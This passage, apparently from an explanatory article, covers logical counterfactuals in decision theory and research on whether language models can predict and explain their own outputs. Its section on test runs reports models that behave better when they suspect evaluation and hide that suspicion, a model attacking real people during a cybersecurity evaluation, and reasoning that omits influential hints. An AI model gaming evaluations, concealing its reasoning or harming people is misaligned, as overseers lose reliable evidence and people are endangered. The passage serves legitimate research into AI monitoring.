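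The method that Soares and Fallenstein describe has other limits. It depends on whether a proof exists, which no algorithm can always determine, and it fails when chance affects the outcome, because there may be nothing to prove. It can also fail when applied to a different program. Suppose a program always chooses "Low", which yields 1, when "Medium" would yield 2 and "High" would yield 3. We can prove that the program doesn't choose Medium, so we can also prove that if it chooses Medium, it gets 3. The method may therefore pick Medium as the best choice. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent too. People who ask what a finished model would have achieved by acting differently face much the same problem, because they may already know what it did.

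Adding uncertainty does not solve the problem either. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent that can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses its choice, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. An agent that expects to take the $1 will regard taking the $100 as evidence of a cosmic ray, and so of a net loss of $900. If it treats this as a reason to take the $1, it will fulfill its own expectation.

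Exploration is a partial solution. The agent takes each action with some small probability, at moments it can't predict, and learns from the results. After enough similar choices, it will discover that $10 is better than $5. But an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken as a matter of policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the example of an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. A random theft might go well because the interviewer can't foresee it, but an agent whose policy is to steal won't get the job.

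A further proposal treats the agent as an input to the program that computes the payoff. The agent looks for proofs about what a copy of itself would receive if the copy were edited to take the $10. These proofs are simple, their conclusions are true, and Löb's theorem causes no trouble. But this is the interventional answer again, and it has the usual weakness when other programs read the agent's code. If an opponent cooperates only with agents whose cooperation depends on the opponent's, it will defect against a copy edited to cooperate unconditionally. The agent will therefore conclude that cooperation is pointless.

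*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and it offers two replacements that avoid the problem. These replacements may stop an agent from proving P before it acts, but they don't settle what would have followed from taking the $10.

### Functional decision theory

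Yudkowsky and Soares accept impossible suppositions and build a theory of choice on them. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two agents who reason identically but can't communicate. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, that agent gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because that adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. But this reasoning changes the agent's choice while holding the twin's fixed, which is impossible if both run the same deterministic program. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its twin to two working calculators that are both adding 6,288 and 1,048. If one shows 7,336, the other will too, even if neither affects the other.

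In functional decision theory, the agent intervenes on the output of its decision function instead of on its physical action. If V is the value of the outcome, it chooses the a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

FDT(P, G, x) is the decision function's output given the agent's probabilities P, a graph G of what depends on what, and an observation x. Causal decision theory uses the agent's action instead. When an agent following functional decision theory supposes that the function returns "defect", it also supposes that its twin defects, so defecting is worth $1,000 and cooperating is worth $1,000,000.

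In Newcomb's problem, the prediction also depends on the function, so the agent takes one box. In the Smoking Lesion, the lesion does not depend on it, so the agent smokes. Functional decision theory can also differ from both causal and evidential decision theory. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000, to be paid in the city. The driver can tell with 99 percent accuracy whether the hitchhiker will pay. Once the hitchhiker reaches the city, paying brings no further benefit, so followers of causal or evidential decision theory would refuse. The driver foresees this and leaves them behind. Under functional decision theory, the driver's prediction depends on the same function as the decision in the city, so the hitchhiker pays, and will usually have got the lift.

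Another example separates correlations that depend on the function from those that do not. An honest predictor sends a homeowner a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- The house has no termites, and the homeowner will pay.
- The house has termites, and the homeowner won't pay.

Once the letter has arrived, paying is proof that there are no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because the decision function does not affect whether there are termites.

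### Which facts change with the output

All these answers rely on the graph G, but Yudkowsky and Soares give no general method for drawing it. They would have liked an operator that takes any mathematical sentence and works out what would be true if that sentence were true, but they concede that it is unclear how to define one. They call discovering such dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Soares and Fallenstein explain that this is hard because a graph would have to account for the agent's algorithm when someone had written it in another programming language, and for an opponent who copies the agent only 80 percent of the time.

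To ask what would happen if it acted otherwise, an agent that knows its own output has to suppose something it knows to be false. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. Their comparison is of limited help, because a mathematician reasoning about such a conjecture doesn't yet know whether it is true.

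In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises more specific worries. Mathematicians suppose impossible things in proofs by contradiction, but they then accept anything that follows. By that standard, if functional decision theory had recommended taking both boxes, every conclusion would follow, including that the second box was both empty and full. An agent could avoid this by remaining certain of the basic axioms while supposing something they refute, but its probabilities would then be incoherent. It is also unclear what else to hold fixed when supposing that the function gave a different output in one problem, such as its outputs in other problems. If those outputs change too, an agent might choose an action because of the advantages of choosing a different action in another problem.

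William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and no minus sign whenever ours does. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the sign has the opposite meaning there, but different algorithms if it means what it does here. Sutter and colleagues showed that almost any algorithm fits a neural network if the translation between them is complicated enough, which makes MacAskill's objection harder to dismiss.

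MacAskill also points out that a predictor need not simulate anyone. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor could beat chance by asking people where they come from. The prediction then seems merely correlated with the choice, so functional decision theory would apparently recommend taking both boxes, even though recommending one box was supposed to be part of its appeal. MacAskill calls the theory a "promissory note" until someone provides the missing rule.

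His best-known objection is a case where the recommendation is clear. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb there after predicting that the agent would take the right box, and wrote a note explaining this. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box even though the agent can see the bomb, because if the function returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not put a bomb there.

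The theory's defenders can reply that almost everyone who would go left in this situation never faces it, and saves $100. Schwarz and MacAskill accept that being a certain kind of agent can be beneficial, but deny that this makes each of the agent's actions rational. The two sides disagree partly about what to hold fixed. Functional decision theory lets the contents of the box vary with the output, even after the agent has observed them, while its critics hold the observation fixed.

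### Avoiding impossible suppositions

Jessica Taylor has proposed two ways to do without logical counterfactuals. The first, counterfactual nonrealism, holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted otherwise. While an agent is deciding, it doesn't know which action it will take, so several are possible as far as it knows, and it can compare them using ordinary "if" statements. Once it knows what it did, every "if" statement about an action it didn't take is trivially true and no longer useful.

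This fits how proof-searching agents work, but it leaves them exposed to spurious proofs. It also makes criticism difficult, because someone who already knows what an agent did can't use the same statements to judge whether it should have done something else.

Taylor's second proposal, which she came to prefer, is policy-dependent source code. A policy specifies an action for every possible history of observations. A given program can implement only one policy, so an agent that had acted otherwise would have had different code. If a robot reads that its code is A and then turns left, then in the counterfactual where it turns right, its code is B and it reads B. This counterfactual is backtracking, because the programmers would have had to write something else, but it doesn't contradict mathematics. A proof that code A takes the $5 doesn't show what would follow from taking the $10, because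 an agent that took the $10 would not have been running A.

Schwarz makes a similar suggestion when he asks why Yudkowsky and Soares don't have the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Agents of that kind are possible, so the agent would not be supposing something impossible.

Choosing the alternative code is difficult. Suppose a robot has learned over many rounds that turning left always pays $10 and turning right pays $5. A program that turns right despite this experience would be strange, and the most likely world containing one might differ from ours in other ways. If turning right usually pays $100 in that world, the robot would turn right for a reason unrelated to its own situation. Taylor replies that it is even stranger to suppose that a program designed to maximise money turns right when left pays more. Even if that is true, the proposal still needs a measure of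 closeness between programs, and Taylor does not consider the theory fully worked out.

### Trained networks

For a language model at temperature zero, "What would it have written if the prompt had mentioned the user's age?" is an ordinary counterfactual, since the model has a fixed reply to that prompt too. "What if it had given a different reply to the same prompt?" assumes something mathematically inconsistent with the model's parameters. Random sampling removes the contradiction, because other replies then have some probability. Fixing the state of the random number generator as well brings the contradiction back.

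Today's chatbots do not choose their replies by searching for proofs about their own code, so the Löbian argument does not apply to them directly. MIRI presents the five-and-ten problem as a sign of confusion about what choice is, not as a prediction that intelligent machines will get stuck on it. A less formal version of the mistake is easier to imagine. A model that is confident it always refuses a certain request could infer, from that habit alone, that complying must be terrible.

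People can still ask about a different reply to the same prompt if they specify what else changes. An engineer can overwrite the reply and let the conversation continue, which shows what would follow from that text in that conversation. They can also suppose that the parameters were different, as in Taylor's second proposal. This is possible because training could have produced other parameters, but those parameters would probably have changed the model's replies to other prompts too. The proximal objective that Bae and colleagues use for training data is one way to look for a nearby network.

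Functional decision theory gives a third reading, in which the reply changes wherever the same network receives the same prompt. Suppose ten thousand customers of a bank send a chatbot the same question, and at temperature zero it advises all of them to leave their savings where they are. Overwriting one reply would move only one customer's money, but if the network's output for that prompt had been "withdraw everything", all ten thousand would have read it and the bank might have failed.

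## How well models predict what they would do

Before launching a chatbot, a bank could ask it what it would tell customers who wanted to move their savings. The reply would be a self-prediction, a model's answer to a question about what it would output on a given prompt. The bank can check this counterfactual by sending the chatbot that prompt in a separate conversation.

"If the prompt were x*, my output would have property p" is true when the model's output for x* has that property. At temperature zero, the main views of counterfactuals agree on the answer if the question specifies the whole prompt. At higher temperatures, the correct answer is a probability. Sampling still causes little difficulty, because the disputes about which noise to hold fixed only concern outputs the model has already produced, and the model hasn't produced any for a purely hypothetical prompt.

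### Predicting one short output

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave models a prompt introduced by "Suppose you were asked the following" and asked about the reply they would give. The model might have to predict the second character of its reply, whether it would continue a sequence with an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers then ran the prompt by itself at temperature zero to get the true answer.

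They asked about properties of the output because a model can answer "What would your output be?" by ignoring the opening words and replying to the prompt. They also did not let the models write out reasoning first, because a model might then write the reply and inspect it, which is closer to running the counterfactual than to predicting it.

Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six datasets and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

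A model might improve in this way just by learning patterns in the examples. To check, the researchers trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If learning those patterns fully explained the improvement, the second model should have predicted the first about as well as the first predicted itself.

| Behaviour to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of another model |
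|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's short outputs | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's short outputs | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether Llama 70B gives way to a user's hints or doubts | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

The first two rows suggest privileged access, meaning that a model can learn facts about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data cannot. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

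Two further tests support the same conclusion. In the first, the researchers sampled replies at temperature 1 and compared their frequencies with the model's predictions. For example, a model that answers "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent should predict a 70 percent chance that the second character is "a". On a task of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7, although the training examples contained only its most likely answers. A model trained on another model's behaviour still had an error of 21.3. In the second test, the researchers further trained a GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict itself, using 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7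 percent, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", the network's earlier layers might compute the next word, "Fuji", and later layers might extract its second letter. This would explain why the models could not beat the simple baseline on longer outputs, when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply. A network writes such texts one token at a time, and it probably cannot simulate all those steps before giving a one-word answer.

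The training also did not consistently improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge, or on a test of whether copies of a model can coordinate. Even on the tasks where it helped, the models were wrong about half the time.

### Whether similarity explains the advantage

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, and this might explain why it predicts itself better. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this idea on 21 open models without any extra training. They used pairs of sentences, S₁ and S₂, in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model's direct preference is

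log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each sentence. The researchers compared this with the model's answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

Models' answers and their probabilities both usually identified the grammatical sentence, but the two agreed only weakly. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random seed. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities.

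Models in this experiment were asked which sentence is better English, whereas Binder's were asked what they would write. A model can answer the first question from what it has learned about grammar, so the result does not show that models would fail at explicit "suppose you were asked" questions. It does show that Binder's comparison would be stricter if it trained a near twin of Llama, instead of GPT-4o, to predict Llama.

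The chatbot's self-predictions could be useful even if a twin model also predicted its behavior successfully. People with an identical twin can often predict the twin's reaction by imagining their own, without seeing into the twin's mind. Whether the chatbot has privileged access matters if the bank hopes to learn something from it that a similar model could not provide, but not if the bank only wants a correct answer.

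### Modelling oneself and observing oneself

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, and attributes this to their access to their own learned abstractions. But he reserves "introspection" for access to an internal state, and prefers "self-modelling" for claims like "if I were presented with scenario X, I would respond in manner Y". When a model makes such a claim, it has not yet processed scenario X, so it has no internal state from processing X to observe.

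Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
3. This influence runs inside the network, and not through text that the model has already written.
4. The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not just turn the state directly into words.

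The second condition is a counterfactual, and Lindsey tested it by intervention. In one experiment, he added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injected thought and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Lindsey did not test the fourth condition directly and stresses that the ability is unreliable.

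Another of his experiments comes close to self-prediction. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. To judge this, it has to estimate what it would have said without the interference. It could work this out again from the text or use its activations from before the reply. When Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" to the activations before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect. This suggests that the model relies at least partly on its earlier activations. It could not use this method to predict its response to a prompt it has never processed.

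A model can also have accurate self-knowledge without examining any current state. Lindsey cites work in which models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. He also describes a case where one mechanism judged whether a model knew about a person or thing and a separate one retrieved the facts.

### Predicting how often a behaviour occurs

Safety questions usually concern a model's behaviour across many conversations rather than in a single reply. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, how often they would behave in various ways. One test measured, for each academic subject, how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The researchers calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rose and fell exactly in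 line with the measured rates, and 0 means they did not track them at all.

| Information given | Model's answer about itself | Its answer about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Asking about "capable AI agents in general" therefore worked at least as well as asking the model about itself. Averaging other models' measured behaviour, without asking the target model anything, scored 0.53. When the researchers gave models a record of their own past behaviour, another model that read the same record made better predictions than they did.

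These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because no model would have distinctive behavior to predict. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 percent of the reliable variation in a general-knowledge test was specific to each model. The models differed much more in two tests of how agents behave in customer service, but their self-predictions there scored only 0.11 and 0.22, even when they were given the test questions.

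On tests where a high rate would be harmful, models given only a description predicted rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. This was the one clear effect of asking a model about itself. The larger models were not detectably better at predicting themselves, although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

Training models on records of their own behaviour made them better at the kind of prediction the records covered, but it also changed their behaviour. Suppose a model gives way to objections 40 percent of the time, and training teaches it to report that rate but also lowers the rate to 25 percent. The trained model will then answer 40 percent, which was correct only before training.

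This seems to conflict with Binder's finding that predictions followed a change in behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the results differ because the models were predicting different things. A network computes a short reply in a single pass, so training can connect that computation to a prediction. But no single pass computes the rate of a behaviour across hundreds of prompts, so training may only be able to teach the rate as a memorised fact.

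Training works better when the question concerns a specific change to a prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer*, built a system that finds unexpected replies, edits the prompts and runs each version 30 times. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters. The researchers then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed it by at most 15. Leaving out the cases in between makes the answers clearer but the test easier. After training, the models did substantially better on new cases, including cases from a different source of prompts. Karvonen and colleagues do not take this as evidence that the models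 introspect.

Other recent work supports privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help others predict that behaviour better than explanations from other model families do, even when those models are stronger. Some of this advantage may come from the model drawing on its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such reasoning, had the advantage too. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence overall as mixed.

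### When the re-run looks like a test

All these experiments score a prediction by running the model, so the score can be wrong if the model behaves differently in runs that look like tests. This is unlikely to matter for predicting the second letter of a reply, but it could matter a great deal for a question such as "Would you cheat if you could get away with it?", because the model may behave well in the run meant to check its answer.

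Current models often suspect that they are being tested, and they do not always say so. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on these findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs of one test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier AISI results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

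A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its score only if it changes the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) therefore separates evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model expects a test. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of testing to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, but cheema objects that the company gives little indication of how those choices changed.

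In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. If Fable 5.2 had predicted its 34 percent rate without the line, that prediction would have been off by 27 points when scored on the version with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, but Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports an effect in the same direction: models showed more covert harmful behaviour when researchers removed their awareness of testing.

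Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and true and false descriptions had opposite effects. This may help explain peralice's result, because the added line also gave the benchmark's purpose.

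A model can also mistake real events for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An accurate answer about the consequences of an action is therefore weak evidence that a model would refrain from it.

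### Which world the question is about

If a question specifies the exact prompt, including the developer's instructions, files and earlier messages, running a deterministic model on that prompt gives the right answer even if the model suspects a test. Questions that only describe a situation, such as "What would you do if a customer asked you to help hide income from a lender?", are harder to answer because many prompts fit the description, and the test prompt may contain clues that a real conversation would not.

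On the similarity view, the relevant world is whichever world where a customer makes this request is most like the actual one. If the chatbot is already in use, the request probably comes in an ordinary conversation there, with the chatbot's usual instructions and tools. But if someone asks the question during an evaluation, the closest world may be one where the evaluators type the customer's request themselves. The test would then be the right comparison, although it is not the one the bank cares about.

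On the interventional view, we insert the request and leave everything that does not depend on it unchanged, so the answer depends on where we insert it. A laboratory prompt keeps clues that suggest a test, so a bank deciding whether to launch the chatbot needs to use a copy of a real customer's conversation, which keeps the signs of real use. The bank also needs to disconnect the tools in a way that the model cannot detect.

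On the backtracking view, we ask how such a request would have come about. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is a test, and a contrived scenario appears in one test in ten but only one real conversation in 100,000. Then about 91 percent of the conversations containing the scenario are tests. A model predicting what it would do in the scenario could reasonably base its answer mostly on its behaviour in tests. The bank would still need to know what the model does in the other 9 percent, which involve real customers.

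## How well models say what would have changed their answer

Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to judge loan applications, and a refused applicant asks what would have led to approval. The chatbot has to find an input that would produce an approval, whereas in self-prediction it is given an input and predicts its output. A reply such as "I would have approved you with savings of 30" is a counterfactual self-explanation. The bank can test it by changing the savings to 30 and sending the edited application to the chatbot in a new conversation.

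A good reply proposes a small edit that changes the answer on the re-run. Researchers call changing the answer validity. Suppose the chatbot follows the same rule as the loan classifier, which requires income plus twice savings to reach 100. The applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 25, and distance is the sum of the absolute changes.

| Suggested income and savings | Score | Distance | Result |
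|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 40) | 140 | 35 | Approved, but the edit is seven times as large as necessary |
| (41, 26) | 93 | 2 | A small edit, but the chatbot refuses again |
| (40, 30) | 100 | 5 | Approved with the smallest possible edit |

The third row is the nearest counterfactual explanation. A search program finds it by trying many inputs, but the chatbot usually has to name one without trying any.

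### Edits that are too large or too small

To measure how far an edit overshoots, researchers need to know the smallest edit that would have worked, and they can rarely find it for ordinary text. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used inputs simple enough to list completely. In one task, seven models were given only a person's age and education and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected each model's answer for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They did the same for house prices and heart disease.

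When asked for an edit that would change their answer, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it was usually much too large. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid edit every time, but its edits went further than necessary by an average of 16 percent of the greatest possible distance for income, 42 percent for house prices and 50 percent for heart disease. When it had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the data 46 percent of the time.

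The researchers then asked the models for the smallest edit that would change their answer and told them how distance was measured. Average validity on the income task fell from 97 to 36 percent. Across all models and tasks, the share of replies that gave a smallest valid edit rose from 2.9 to only 14.9 percent.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning, the model never tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if the question concerned some other model. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity on house prices only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent. Unstable answers did not explain the failures, because 91.4 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits on the income task also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, since o3 picked the nearest of four candidates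 in all 1,000 trials.

An applicant who hears that (60, 40) would have been enough learns something true but may save far more than necessary. The false claim about (41, 26) is worse, because the applicant may act on it and be refused again.

### Why the re-run needs a new conversation

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. In one school maths problem, a box holds 2 pounds of jelly beans. Someone adds enough brownies to triple the weight, then 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and then enough sweets to double it. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed the first weight to 3 pounds, but 3.5 pounds would have given 25. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model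 answered 26 in a new conversation.

When the researchers simply asked for a revised maths problem, no model produced valid edits more than 13 percent of the time. They also asked each model to identify which parts of the problem had led to its answer and then revise only those parts. This raised Mistral Small's validity from 0 to more than 70 percent, but the other six models stayed at 10 percent or below. The models did better at reversing the sentiment of film reviews, where six of the seven reached at least 84 percent with the simple request, though their valid edits changed a large part of the text.

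After the simple request, the maths scores were much higher when the re-run was in the original conversation. Mistral Small's validity was 86 percent instead of 0. The model could see the answer it was supposed to reach in that conversation, so only a re-run in a new conversation tests what its answer would have been if the user had asked the revised question in the first place.

### Larger models flip their answers more often

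*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compares ten Llama and Qwen models on two tasks, judging whether a film review is positive and judging whether one sentence follows from another. It measures faithfulness by the flip rate, the share of edits that changed the model's answer. It also measures how much of the original text the edits kept, and what share of the changes fell on words that people had marked as evidence for the answer. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family.

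| Task and family | Flip rate, smallest model | Flip rate, largest model | Changes on marked words, smallest | Changes on marked words, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Llama | 4% | 89% | 33% | 50% |
| Reviews, Qwen | 12% | 87% | 30% | 59% |
| Sentences, Llama | 20% | 89% | 26% | 51% |
| Sentences, Qwen | 51% | 94% | 34% | 50% |

The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. In the main results of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the larger model in a family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons and worse in 5, although they write that smaller models tended to do better.

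Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to list the words behind its answer first and then change only those. The edits were usually smaller and closer to what people had marked, but they tended to flip the answer less often. An explanation can therefore look more reasonable to a person while describing the model less accurately.

These flip rates provide little evidence about self-knowledge. In two of the three versions of the test, the model had to propose an edit that would change the prediction of "the classifier", but it wasn't told that it was the classifier. A model can succeed by replacing "dull" with "engaging", because nearly every sentiment classifier would respond to that edit in the same way. The measure of closeness is also weaker than the one Mayne and colleagues used, because nobody knows the smallest edit that would have changed the model's answer to a film review.

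### Training models to explain themselves

Faithful explanations are hard to collect as training data because nobody can write down in advance why a model gave an answer. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built approximate ones from the model's own probabilities. They blanked out each word w of a text x in turn and measured its influence on the model's answer y:

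influence of w = P(y | x) − P(y | x with w blanked out).

In "I hate waking up early", the most influential word might be "hate". The training examples taught the model to name that word, to blank it out, or to replace it with a word such as "love" that suggested a different answer. The table gives the share of one-word explanations that changed the answer of Tulu-2 13B, an open model, before and after training.

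| Task | Naming the word, before | After | Replacing a word, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of social media posts | 14.0% | 25.5% | 30.3% | 59.5% |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 17.7% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 19.2% |
| Topic of a news item | 18.5% | 28.1% | 4.9% | 41.7% |

Training the model on the correct answers to the tasks did not produce similar gains, so the improvement did not come simply from better classification.

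The gains carried over reliably to new tasks only when the model named words. Training it to do this for sentiment raised its score by 7.2 points on the sentence task and 4.4 points on news topics. Naming was also the only style in which training on single words helped consistently with explanations of different lengths. Learning to name words for sentiment also made the model better at blanking out and replacing them.

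Doi and colleagues checked whether the model had just memorised a list of emotional words. On news topics it named words such as "Iraq" and "Google" instead, so it had learned something more flexible than a fixed list. But a person who had never used the model could have guessed those words too.

### Whether an explanation helps someone predict the model

Researchers can test a chatbot's explanation of its answer even when the user hasn't asked for an edited input. In a test called counterfactual simulatability, they check whether the explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to other questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply this test to free-text explanations.

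In an example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly was hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. Chen and colleagues define an explanation's precision as the share of readers' predictions that match the model's answers, counting only questions the explanation helps to answer. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity of those questions, so it measures how varied they are.

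GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81 to 84 percent on yes-or-no questions that required several facts, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Precision was almost uncorrelated (about 0.02) with how convincing people found the explanations. Training a model to produce explanations people like may therefore not improve precision.

A precision of 84 percent could still be uninformative if readers would have predicted the answers equally well without the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* corrects for this by measuring

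(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, the score is 6 ÷ 20, or 30 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent when other models acted as readers. The questions came from real datasets, and each differed from the original in at most two features. Part of the shortfall was due to chance. Qwen3-32B scored 36 percent, but its answers varied so much between runs that even a reader who knew its most likely answer to every question would have scored only 78 percent.

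Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to drive straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

Human readers gained much less in Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, which could easily be chance in a study of this size. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. One participant read that mail carriers' work was less dangerous than some other jobs and wrongly concluded that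 GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Two language models acted as readers. The weaker one gained about 31 percentage points on average, and the stronger one about 15. On the questions that people also answered, a model reader agreed with them only about 60 percent of the time, so results from model readers are poor evidence that an explanation will help a bank's customers.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

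In a third test, researchers run the model with and without a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the answer changes to B, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this test to models trained to reason at length before answering. Doi and colleagues cite it and a related study as suggesting that such models' reasoning is more faithful than other models' reasoning but could still be improved.

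If a hint changed the answer but the reasoning does not mention it, the reasoning has left out a cause. Sampling makes it hard to tell when this has happened. Suppose a model answers B 30 percent of the time without the hint and 90 percent of the time with it. Under the re-run semantics, when the model answers B with the hint, the probability that it would have answered B without the hint is 0.3. If 70 percent of those replies mention the hint, they might therefore be accurate reports of whether it made a difference. Mentioning a hint is also weak evidence that it mattered, because a model could learn to mention every hint it is given.

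Karvonen and colleagues asked models whether their answer would change without the hint. Training on the effects of other prompt edits also improved accuracy on this question, although none of the training targeted hints. It is less certain that gains on hints carry over to other questions. Karvonen's team cites a training method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts that gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on a broader set of questions.

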